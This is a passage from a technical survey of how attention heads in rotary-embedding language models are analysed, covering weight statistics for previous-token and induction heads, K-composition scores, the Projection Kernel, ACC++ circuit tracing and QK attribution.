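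For pair $m$, let $a_m$ be the complex vector that combines the pair's two rows of $W_Q$, and let $b_m$ do the same for $W_K$. The query arrow is then $a_m^\top x_i$ and the key arrow is $b_m^\top x_j$. With a bar for the complex conjugate, define

$$M_m = a_m\, \overline{b_m}^{\,\top}.$$

In a fully rotated head, the score at offset $\Delta$ becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m \Big[\cos(\theta_m\Delta)\; x_i^\top \mathrm{Re}(M_m)\, x_j \;-\; \sin(\theta_m\Delta)\; x_i^\top \mathrm{Im}(M_m)\, x_j\Big].$$

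At offset 0 every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, which leaves

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_m \mathrm{Re}(M_m).$$

The static matrix is the sum of the real parts and contains none of the imaginary parts. In a partially rotated model such as Pythia, the unrotated dimensions add one more fixed matrix to the sum.

Now keep the two token vectors fixed and change the sign of the offset. The cosines stay the same and the sines change sign, so

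$$s(\Delta) - s(-\Delta) = -\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_m \sin(\theta_m\Delta)\; x_i^\top \mathrm{Im}(M_m)\, x_j.$$

Any difference between looking back and looking forward therefore comes from the imaginary parts. (Li subtracts the query position from the key position, so the paper's version has a plus sign and its plots put the previous token at −1.) In the worked example, both heads have a real part of 0.54, but the imaginary part is −0.84 for the backward head and +0.84 for the forward head. At offset 1, the backward head scores $0.54^2 + 0.84^2 \approx 1$ and the forward head scores $0.54^2 - 0.84^2 \approx -0.42$.

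The real parts still depend on distance, because the cosines change with the offset. A head with no imaginary parts must treat offsets 1 and −1 alike, but it could peak at both the previous and next tokens and still attend only to the previous one, because the causal mask hides the next. Small models that Li trained with the imaginary parts suppressed did this. A previous-token head therefore doesn't strictly need imaginary parts, even if the ones in large trained models rely on them.

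### Two statistics computed from the weights

Li's main statistic, $D_{\text{head}}$, uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of the static matrix:

$$D_{\text{head}} = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

A complex eigenvalue means the matrix turns vectors in some plane as well as stretching them. A symmetric matrix only stretches, so it scores 0. A matrix that turns a plane by 1 radian in either direction has the eigenvalues $\cos 1 \pm \mathrm{i}\sin 1$ and scores 0.84.

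$D_{\text{head}}$ is computed from the static matrix, so it can't distinguish the backward head from the forward head either. Both score 0 because $\cos(1)\,cc^\top$ is symmetric. The statistic can flag a real previous-token head only if that head's static matrix also contains some trace of the rotation, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

The other statistic, which Li calls rope_imag_frac, uses the imaginary parts directly. It measures the share of a head's rotary content that is directional. Li describes it in words and gives a matching ratio as a penalty in the training experiments:

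$$F_{\text{imag}} = \frac{\sum_m \lVert \mathrm{Im}(M_m)\rVert_F^2}{\sum_m \big(\lVert \mathrm{Re}(M_m)\rVert_F^2 + \lVert \mathrm{Im}(M_m)\rVert_F^2\big)}.$$

A random head scores about 0.5. The backward and forward heads both score $\sin^2 1$, or 0.71, because squaring removes the sign. This statistic can therefore identify a head that treats the two directions differently, but not which direction it prefers.

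A previous-token head can also have a very low imaginary share. In the head that Wendler built by hand, a pair with frequency $\theta$ has an imaginary share of $\sin^2\theta$. This is tiny for slow pairs, which barely rotate over one token and so add a lot of real content and almost no imaginary content. With eight equally strong pairs and a base of 10,000, the whole head scores only 0.10, far below a random head, even though its attention to the previous token can be made arbitrarily sharp.

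Both statistics need a baseline, because some properties of a head's eigenvalues follow from algebra rather than training. O'Desky proves that, in almost any head whose dimension is at most half that of the residual stream, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the symmetric part are negative. The proof covers rotary heads too. An even split is therefore no evidence that a head suppresses attention to similar tokens. An earlier study had suggested that negative eigenvalues made a GPT-2 head do this, after finding that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of its symmetric part were negative.

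Li's baseline for $D_{\text{head}}$ is a matrix with the same singular values but random directions. The baseline averages 0.61 in GPT-2, so even a randomly oriented head looks strongly rotational.

### The comparison of seven models

The seven-model ranking mentioned earlier was based on $D_{\text{head}}$. The top five previous-token heads ranked high in rotary models and low in the others.

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of the top five |
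|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 14 |
| GPT-2 small | learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 23 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, all dimensions | 79 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, 25% of dimensions | 85 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, 25% of dimensions | 89 |

The three rotary models rank highest of the seven in this ranking. If position scheme made no difference, that would happen with probability 1/35, or 0.029, because there are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven. This is the lowest p-value possible with seven models. The separation also holds when Li uses the top one, three or ten heads, or leaves out any one model. Li gives a far smaller p-value for the heads taken individually but calls it descriptive, because heads in the same model share layers and training.

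The rotary previous-token heads have high percentiles because training reduced $D_{\text{head}}$ in most heads and left it nearly unchanged in these, not because training made them unusually rotational. Their $D_{\text{head}}$ is around 0.61, much like a random head's, while the median for all heads in their models is 0.40–0.45. So only a head's rank within a trained model is informative, not the raw value. The same caution applies to rope_imag_frac. In Pythia-410m's main previous-token head, it finishes training at 0.578, which is only slightly above the random value but still among the highest in the model.

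A correlation over all the heads in a model can mislead. $D_{\text{head}}$ correlates positively with the previous-token score in all seven models, at 0.25 to 0.62, including the four where the best previous-token heads rank near the bottom. In most of the models, part of this correlation comes from heads that barely attend to the previous token. For this reason Li recommends the two statistics for screening heads only in rotary models. In those models, rope_imag_frac correlates with the previous-token score at 0.42 to 0.53, which is enough to shorten a list of candidates, but many heads on the list will be ranked wrongly.

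### Does $D_{\text{head}}$ really track the rotation?

The static matrix does not contain the imaginary parts, yet $D_{\text{head}}$ is still related to previous-token attention. Li proposes that this is because $D_{\text{head}}$ tracks the imaginary parts indirectly.

To test this, Li first measured the correlation between $D_{\text{head}}$ and the previous-token score while controlling for the size of the matrix's antisymmetric part, a simpler measure of direction. The correlation was 0.35 in Pythia-410m, 0.50 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.33 in Llama. When Li also controlled for rope_imag_frac and the average frequency of a head's imaginary content, it shrank by 61%, 38% and about 98% respectively. With a fully rank-based method the reductions were 47%, 10% and 70%, so their size depends a good deal on the method.

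A permutation control weakens the explanation. Li randomly reordered the rotated coordinates, using the same order for the queries and the keys. This leaves the static matrix and $D_{\text{head}}$ unchanged but scrambles which coordinates are paired and which frequency each pair has. Controlling for the scrambled features still removed 31–38% of the correlation on average, though it should have had little effect if the true pairing mattered. Compared with 50 scrambled versions, the true pairing did significantly better in Pythia-410m ($p=0.039$) but not in Pythia-1.4B ($p=0.12$).

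The scrambling never mixes rotated dimensions with unrotated ones, so much of the effect in Pythia could reflect how heavily a head uses its rotated dimensions, regardless of what it does with them. This can't explain the effect in Llama, which rotates all its dimensions. But in Llama, rope_imag_frac alone explained almost none of the correlation (it went from 0.33 to 0.32), while the average frequency alone explained all of it. The evidence about what $D_{\text{head}}$ responds to therefore differs between the two model families.

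As another control, Li took the three models with learned absolute positions, paired up their coordinates as if the models were rotary, and computed rope_imag_frac. It had no significant correlation with previous-token attention, so the calculation doesn't produce a signal where there is no rotation.

### Removing the imaginary part

The strongest evidence that the imaginary parts matter comes from an ablation, which doesn't depend on $D_{\text{head}}$. Li set every $\mathrm{Im}(M_m)$ to zero in one head at a time, covering every head in the three rotary models, and measured the model's loss on an induction task each time. In the worked example, this ablation would change the backward head's score from $\cos(\Delta-1)$ to $0.54\cos\Delta$. The peak would move from the previous token to the current one, and the previous token's score would fall from 1 to 0.29.

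| Model | Head with the largest effect | Its previous-token rank | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | layer 5, head 2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 1, head 11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 14, head 26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each of the three models, the head whose ablation did the most damage was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. These matches would be extremely unlikely if the damage were unrelated to previous-token attention. Llama's highest-ranked previous-token head is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed the induction heads. In Pythia-410m, the ablation also flattened the head's peak at the previous token.

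The ablation made induction much worse, but the models could still do some of it, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that the ablation eliminates induction. If the losses use natural logarithms, Pythia-410m's typical probability for the correct token fell from about 59% to 11%, and Llama's from 74% to 40%. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a probability of 0.002%, or a loss of 10.8.

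The effect is also concentrated in very few heads. Depending on the model, 92–99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01, including other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5. Li suggests that such heads may be redundant, with others compensating when one is removed. A high score on a weight statistic therefore doesn't show that the model needs the head.

Li doesn't report the effect of removing a similar amount of the *real* part from the same heads. In Pythia-410m's head, the imaginary parts make up more than half of the rotary content, so removing them is a large intervention. The results show that these heads need their imaginary parts to work, but not that the imaginary parts matter more than the real ones.

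### A statistic for heads that ignore position

An induction head needs nearly the opposite property. A match should count just as much 2,000 tokens back as 20 tokens back. Bento measures how far a head's QK matrix changes with distance. Writing $G(\Delta)$ for $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, the statistic is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}\frac{\lVert G(\Delta)-G(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal D = \{1,2,4,8,\dots\},$$

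where the offsets run up to the context length. Bento uses powers of two because the rotary frequencies are also evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

If a head has a single pair, and the pair's two rows of $W_Q$ are perpendicular and equally long, each offset $\Delta$ contributes $2-2\cos(\theta\Delta)$, and $\rho$ is the average over all offsets. A context of 2,048 tokens gives twelve offsets. With a frequency $\theta$ of 1, offset 1 contributes 0.92, offset 4 contributes 3.31, and $\rho$ is 2.03. With a frequency of 0.0001, offset 1 contributes about 0.00000001, offset 2,048 contributes only 0.04, and $\rho$ is about 0.005. So $\rho$ is high for heads that rely on fast pairs and low for heads that rely on slow ones.

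Bento proves that if $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on distance at any of the sampled offsets, whatever the tokens are. A high $\rho$ shows only that the weights allow position to affect the scores. On a particular input, position might still have no effect.

Bento then compared $\rho$ with induction scores on repeated random sequences. The rank correlation was −0.74 in SmolLM2-135M, −0.71 in TinyLlama-1.1B, −0.59 in Mistral-7B and −0.55 in SmolLM2-1.7B. Heads with low $\rho$ tend to be better at induction, as one would expect if they match content regardless of distance. Consistent with this, Li found that the static matrices of induction heads look like those of content-matching heads, although Li had predicted they would be strongly directional. If an induction head's matrix barely changes with distance, the static version is a fair approximation, which may be why Li could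 still use it to trace Pythia-410m's induction heads back to the main previous-token head.

A low $\rho$ isn't enough to identify an induction head. The ten strongest induction heads in Mistral-7B are all in the lowest 30% by $\rho$, but that group contains roughly 300 heads. The shortlist is much more useful in TinyLlama, where the ten strongest are in the lowest 7%. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token could have a $\rho$ as low as an induction head's, because it also matches content at any distance. To perform induction, a head must also read what a previous-token head wrote and copy the token it finds, and $\rho$ measures neither.

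Bento calls a low $\rho$ "necessary but not sufficient" for induction. The correlations support "not sufficient" better than "necessary". Algebraically, a head with a moderate $\rho$ could still do induction over short distances, where the slower pairs have hardly turned. The reported p-values, all below $10^{-40}$, are also hard to trust if they treat every head as independent. Li estimated that, because heads share layers and training, the number of independent observations is roughly four to seven times smaller than the number of heads.

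Another weakness is that $\rho$ can differ between two heads with identical attention patterns. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores can change $\rho$, but it leaves the attention pattern unchanged because the softmax cancels it. Bento expects weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to keep this problem small, but gives no measurement.

Bento also used $\rho$ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that rescales the rotary frequencies so that a model can handle longer inputs. YaRN usually makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary lengths. In Mistral-7B, applying it to all heads raised perplexity on short inputs from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. But changing half as many heads might do less damage whichever half was chosen, and Bento doesn't compare this result with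 a random half.

### Positional kernels

None of these statistics shows which offset a head prefers. For that, one needs the score at every offset with the content held fixed, a curve known as a positional kernel. After choosing a query-side vector $x$ and a key-side vector $y$, one computes

$$\kappa(\Delta) = \frac{x^\top W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K\, y}{\sqrt d}.$$

The calculation takes little compute, since one real and one imaginary number determine each pair's contribution at all offsets. It also distinguishes the two heads described at the start of this section, because the backward head's kernel is $\cos(\Delta-1)$ and the forward head's is $\cos(\Delta+1)$.

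The difficulty is choosing $x$ and $y$. In the first layer, the token embeddings are a natural choice, and they are part of the weights. In later layers, a head reads a mixture of everything earlier layers have written.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weights into simpler components and computes how strongly each query component interacts with each key component at every offset. Some interactions change sharply with the offset. Others are flat, so their effect on attention depends only on whether the right content is present. A single head can therefore have several kernels, which $D_{\text{head}}$ or $\rho$ would reduce to one number. The interaction strengths aren't directly comparable between heads, since each head applies its own softmax. The paper pairs them with a second measure that uses real data.

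*TriAttention* (2026) runs the model on a calibration dataset instead of relying on the weights alone. It averages each head's queries and keys before rotation, then puts the averages into the same sum of cosines that Cheng and colleagues used for slash heads. This predicts how the head's scores vary with offset. The researchers compared the predictions with the head's actual scores at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In versions of Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the average correlation over all heads was above 0.5, and the most common values were between 0.6 and 0.9. The researchers needed a prediction for every head, not only the positional ones, because the method is for deciding which stored keys a model can discard.

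A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variance, so in the average head the kernel captures a real preference for certain distances, but much of the attention still depends on content. The same work also shows why nearly constant queries and keys are not enough to identify a positional head. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of heads had queries that pointed in almost the same direction regardless of the text, but the small remaining variation can still determine where a head attends if it lines up with the right keys.

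### What each method can find

| Method | What it needs | What it can flag | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static QK matrix | weights | content matching that barely changes with distance | scores away from offset 0 |
| $D_{\text{head}}$ (Li) | weights | in rotary models, heads that rank high for rotation, including the strongest previous-token heads | direction and preferred offset |
| rope_imag_frac (Li) | weights and the rotary pairing | heads that treat backward and forward differently | which direction they prefer |
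| $\rho$ (Bento) | weights and the rotary frequencies | heads that could match content at any distance | whether they perform induction |
| Positional kernel | weights, plus content vectors | preferred offset and direction | attention that depends on content |

To find previous-token heads in a rotary model, one could use rope_imag_frac to narrow down the candidates and then compute kernels for the remaining heads. The ordinary previous-token score is a more direct test, since it takes only a few runs of the model and rotation doesn't distort it. The weight statistics are more useful for explaining how a head produces its pattern, or for screening models that take a lot of compute to run. Bento reports no previous-token scores, so it isn't known how well a high $\rho$ would identify those heads.

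The evidence for the statistics is thin. Li's work is a single-author preprint that covers rotary models from only two families, Pythia and Llama, and only one ALiBi model, BLOOM-1b1. Bento's is a single-author workshop abstract that covers four models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Bento's four models have no bias terms, the constant vectors that some models add to their queries and keys, and Li's statistics leave biases out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the nearly constant queries and keys of Qwen2.5's slash heads to these vectors. In a model like Qwen2.5, $D_{\text{head}}$, rope_imag_frac and $\rho$ could all miss a previous-token head whose position signal comes mainly from the biases. A kernel built from average queries and keys would include the biases.

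## How can the link between the two heads be traced?

An induction head works only if its keys contain what a previous-token head wrote. The K-composition score measures this link from the weights, but in a rotary model the induction head's QK matrix changes with the offset between query and key positions, so the score does too.

### K-composition at different offsets

With the rotation included, the score for an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ becomes

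$$\text{K-comp}(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to $h_2$. The offset $\Delta$ is the distance from the induction head's query to the token it attends to, which is 24 in the usual random-token test.

Suppose the later head has a single coordinate pair. Its keys read two perpendicular directions of the residual stream, one into each coordinate, while its queries use only the first coordinate. The earlier head writes only to the direction that feeds the second coordinate. At offset 0, the score is 0 because the query doesn't use the coordinate that holds what the earlier head wrote. At other offsets $\Delta$, rotation by the angle $\theta\Delta$ moves part of the key into the first coordinate, and the score becomes $|\sin(\theta\Delta)|$.

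| Offset | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.001 | Key-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static matrix) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 0.024 | 0.71 |

The static score misses a strong link at offset 24 for the fast pair but is nearly right for the slow pair. Bento's results suggest that induction heads rely mostly on slow pairs.

The example is extreme because the queries ignore one coordinate completely. In general, the numerator can vary across offsets by a factor of at most the condition number of $W_Q$, which is the ratio of the most $W_Q$ stretches any direction (its largest singular value) to the least (its smallest). If $W_Q$ stretches every direction equally, rotation doesn't change the score.

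One could calculate the score at every offset, but an induction head's target can be any distance back, so no single offset is the right one to report. A simpler option is to leave the query weights out. Rotation preserves length, so

$$\lVert R(\Delta)\, W_K\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F = \lVert W_K\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F$$

at every offset. Dividing by the norms of $W_K$ and $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ gives the key-only score in the last column of the table.

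The key-only score shows whether the earlier head's output reaches the later head's keys, but not whether any query matches it. It also can't replace the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used, which needs the query weights. Many newer models share key weights between heads. In Llama-3-8B, for example, four heads share each set, so all four get the same key-only score with any given earlier head, even if only one of them performs induction.

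### The static score in Pythia-410m

The static score can still find the right head in a rotary model. For each of three induction heads in Pythia-410m, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* ranks every head in earlier layers by its static K-composition score with that induction head. Head 5.2 (layer 5, head 2, counting from zero) came first all three times, out of 128 candidates for head 8.6, 160 for head 10.9 and 176 for head 11.14. It is the model's strongest previous-token head and the one that mattered most in the paper's ablations.

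The score also rose during the same period of training in which previous-token attention and induction appeared. Li measured it at 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m. It stayed at its starting level for the first half a billion tokens, then rose between about one and four billion tokens.

Pythia is a fairly easy test, though, because it leaves 75% of each head's dimensions unrotated. If the induction heads do most of their matching in those dimensions, the static score is almost exact. Li reports no K-composition ranks for Llama-3-8B, which rotates every dimension.

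A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the link. Path patching can test this by changing only what one head sends to another. Li leaves that test for future work.

### Composition scores in models without rotation

Composition scores are hard to interpret even in models without rotary embeddings. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed them for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

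The scores became much clearer when the researchers used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into pieces. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and the pieces add up to the original matrix. For example, head 8.6 helps stop head 9.9 from copying the wrong name. One of head 8.6's 64 pieces had a composition score with head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average piece.

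This worked for links through a later head's queries and values, but not through its keys. Merullo and colleagues tested one link through keys, between a previous-token head and an induction head, and found no channel of one or two dimensions for it. A plausible reason is that a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which probably takes many directions. The link may still be visible in the full matrices. Li found that in GPT-2, the main previous-token head, 4.11, ranked first for all three induction heads tested.

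Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe three weaknesses of composition scores:

- The score gives extra weight to the directions that a matrix stretches most, so a few strong directions can hide how much two heads overlap in the rest.
- Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves their product unchanged but can change the score.
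- Matrix norms vary between layers, and standard ways of simplifying a model's weights before analysis can change the scores substantially.

Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores strength and compares only directions. The earlier head's output weights span a subspace of the residual stream, which contains everything the head can write. The later head's key weights span another, which contains everything its keys can read. If $U$ and $V$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

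$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\alpha_i,$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, known as principal angles. In GPT-2 small, the result runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces, and random subspaces would average about 5.3. Rotation can't affect it, because $R(\Delta)W_K$ reads from the same subspace as $W_K$. But it uses no query weights, so it has the same blind spot as the key-only score. It also counts a direction in which a head barely writes as much as one in which it writes strongly.

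In a two-layer attention-only model, the Projection Kernel was high for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the two best previous-token heads to the best induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and was noisier overall. In GPT-2 small, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 across all output-to-key pairs, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, so they gave different rankings for the pairs that a researcher would look at first.

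Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested how well each measure found heads that earlier researchers had linked to indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for output-to-key links, where 1 is perfect. The simple key score compares the later head's key weights with the earlier head's output weights and leaves out the query and value weights.

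| Model | Position scheme | Composition score | Simple key score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned absolute | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| BLOOM-560M | ALiBi | 0.157 | 0.261 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | rotary | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.369 |

The simple key score beat the full composition score by 0.104 in both Qwen2, which uses rotation, and BLOOM, which does not. The improvement in Qwen2 may therefore come from something other than rotation distorting the full score.

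The test also gives credit for finding heads on the list, whether or not the two heads in a pair communicate. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads were on the list, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

In the same study, head 4.11 overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads, as measured by the Projection Kernel. This is a reason for caution about Li's GPT-2 result, because the head might rank first for induction heads partly because so many heads can read its output. Comparing its rank for induction heads with its rank for other later heads, in Pythia as well as GPT-2, would help to settle this.

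### ACC++ and the fixed matrix

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces which earlier components made a head attend to a particular token in one prompt, whereas a score computed from the weights covers every possible input at once. It builds on attention-causal communication (ACC), which Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University introduced in 2025. In rotary models, the original ACC used a separate QK matrix for each position, while ACC++ uses one matrix per head and applies the rotation to the token vectors.

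To do this, it needs the pseudoinverse of the query weights, written $W_Q^+$. The query weights reduce a residual-stream vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions to a much shorter query. The pseudoinverse turns a query back into a residual-stream vector that would produce it. One can therefore compute the query, rotate it and convert the result back:

$$T^Q_i = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q, \qquad T^K_j = W_K^+ R_j W_K.$$

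Applying these maps to the two token vectors and then using the static matrix gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(T^Q_i x_i)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, (T^K_j x_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

This equals the full rotary score because $W_Q W_Q^+$ and $W_K W_K^+$ are both identity matrices. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* illustrates the same idea with a projection from three dimensions to two, where a suitable rotation before the projection gives the same result as a rotation after it.

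The cancellation requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each to have linearly independent rows. In practice, both matrices must also have moderate condition numbers, or rounding errors would make the result inaccurate. The researchers found condition numbers below 1,000, and usually much lower, in every head of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The previous-token head that Wendler built by hand would fail the independence requirement. Its weights read a single direction of the residual stream, so a rotated query could not be converted back into a residual stream vector.

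ACC++ also converts bias terms into constant vectors and adds them to the token vectors before rotation. It can therefore include position signals that come from biases, which Li's statistics leave out.

### Tracing a circuit from one forward pass

ACC++ runs the model once on a prompt and stores the residual stream. It then works backwards from the components that directly affect the logit of interest. For each head it reaches and each token the head attends to strongly, it does the following:

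1. It applies the singular value decomposition to the head's static QK matrix. This gives up to $d$ channels, each pairing one direction on the query side with one on the key side.
2. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, then splits each output across the channels. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using a method called integrated gradients. This scales all the head's scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way.
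4. It removes candidates in order of their estimated contribution, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the links in the circuit.

It then repeats the process for each earlier head it finds. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has around 7,500 candidates on each side, because more than a hundred earlier components can each write to 64 channels.

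ACC++ treats key-side candidates differently from query-side ones. It removes a key-side candidate from every available token, because the attention weight depends on the scores of all of them. For an induction head, this means removing what the previous-token head wrote in that channel at every position, then checking whether the induction head still attends more to the right token than to the others.

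The researchers set the threshold between $1.5/n$ and $2.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of available tokens, because the distributions of attention weights in their models bent in that range. With 20 tokens and the higher setting, the threshold is 0.125. They describe this as a rule of thumb and leave a better method for future work.

ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than the original ACC in tests on three tasks, which were indirect object identification, a task about gendered pronouns, and one about choosing a larger number.

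| Task | Model | Components, ACC → ACC++ | Links, ACC → ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 |
| Gendered pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 → 33 | 132 → 52 |
| Gendered pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 → 8 | 806 → 7 |
| Larger number | Pythia-160M | 78 → 43 | 177 → 88 |

ACC++ recovered known circuits with about the same precision and recall as the original method. Removing the signals it found changed the models' performance on the indirect object task much more than removing random signals did. The smaller circuits can't be credited to the new treatment of rotation alone, because ACC++ also defines its candidates more narrowly and takes the softmax into account, whereas the original used a linear approximation.

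The researchers also used a language model to describe each signal from the 40 text excerpts where it was strongest. They then used a second model to judge whether the description fitted 20 of those excerpts better than 20 random ones. A description only had to do better than chance for its signal to count as interpretable. 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma is also the largest of the three models, so its low figure may have nothing to do with rotation.

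None of the three tasks isolates induction on repeated random tokens, so the results don't directly show that ACC++ can recover the link from a previous-token head to an induction head in a rotary model. The method also doesn't trace back through MLP layers. If an MLP transforms the previous-token head's output before it reaches the induction head, the trace stops at the MLP.

### Where the position dependence goes

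ACC++ keeps the position dependence but moves it into $T^Q_i$ and $T^K_j$, which are different at every position. The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the same at every offset.

A drawback of this move is that the way a rotary score divides among the ACC++ channels depends on where the tokens are in the prompt, even though the score itself, for a given query and key, depends only on the distance between them. Consider a head with two coordinates, where one channel uses the first coordinate of both query and key and the other uses the second. Suppose the query and key both point along the first coordinate after rotation, so the whole score comes from the first channel. If both tokens shift further along the prompt by the same distance, enough to rotate the query and key by another 90 degrees, the score stays the same but all of it now comes from the second channel.

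A link from a previous-token head to an induction head could therefore appear under different channels in two prompts just because one has a longer opening. The effect should be small for slow pairs, which rotate only slightly over a few tokens, and larger for fast ones.

This could affect one of the paper's main findings. The researchers measured how similar two circuits were by comparing their links and the channels those links used. In GPT-2 small, circuits for the indirect object task fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of smaller groups that matched the wording of the prompt, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then".

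Different wording can also change token positions, so some of Pythia's apparent sensitivity to wording might come from rotation moving the same signal between channels. One could check this by adding a few neutral tokens to the start of each prompt, or by comparing circuits only by the heads they contain.

The calculated scores are still exact for a single prompt. Problems arise when researchers compare channels across prompts or treat a channel as a fixed property of a head.

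### Splitting a score into pairs of features

ACC++ divides attention scores along directions taken from the weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use directions learned from the model's activity instead. Their method, QK attribution, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each residual-stream vector from a small number of features. A feature is a direction that ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as "first name". If $f$ and $g$ are feature directions, and $a_f$ and $b_g$ measure how active they are at the query and key positions, the score becomes

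$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; f^\top W_{QK}\, g \;+\; \text{terms for the bias and the reconstruction error}.$$

Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token, raises or lowers the score. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs matter most.

Researchers at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the heads that copy "Sally" to the end, the main interactions amounted to a search for any name and a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names.

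They also looked for the earlier step, where information about "Aunt" reaches the first "Sally". The heads responsible gave high scores when the query was a first name and the key was an earlier title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads wrote a feature meaning that the last token was "Aunt", which is what a previous-token head should contribute. In a second prompt, about "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" at the current token interacted with features for "token after 'Mary'" at the earlier one. K-composition should produce this match, and here it occurred in ordinary text.

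Kamath and colleagues left out positional information, so their explanation of the earlier step is incomplete. They point out that position should matter if a text contains several titled names, since "Sally" should then attend to the nearest title. They also describe QK attribution only for attention with a fixed QK matrix. They note that the score in rotary models also depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream, but they expect the basic approach to carry over.

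The decomposition of the attention score still works for a particular pair of tokens if one replaces $W_{QK}$ with $W_Q^\top R(\Delta)W_K$, where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for the offset $\Delta$ between them. The terms then add up to the correct score, but two features can interact strongly at one distance and weakly at another.

Leaving out the rotation would be a serious problem for previous-token heads of the kind Cheng and colleagues described, if their queries and keys are both nearly constant. Without the rotation, the interaction between the two constant parts would be the same for every earlier token and cancel in the softmax, so the list of feature pairs would omit the main reason for the head's behaviour.

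QK attribution also explains attention scores rather than attention weights. A token may receive attention because other tokens have low scores, and Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by inspecting the negative terms by hand. ACC++ handles this better because it recalculates the softmax after each removal.

### Dictionaries for queries and keys

An autoencoder for the whole residual stream learns many features that a given layer's attention never uses. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trains one dictionary of features for a layer's queries and another for its keys. The dictionaries are trained mainly to reproduce the layer's attention pattern, so they don't need to capture differences between scores that are too low to matter after the softmax.

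A second stage finds which query features interact with which key features. The researchers multiplied out every combination of features for every head, then trained a mask to delete the combinations that the attention pattern didn't depend on. With 2,400 features in each dictionary and 12 heads, a layer of GPT-2 small started with about 69 million combinations, of which between 25,000 and 51,000 remained.

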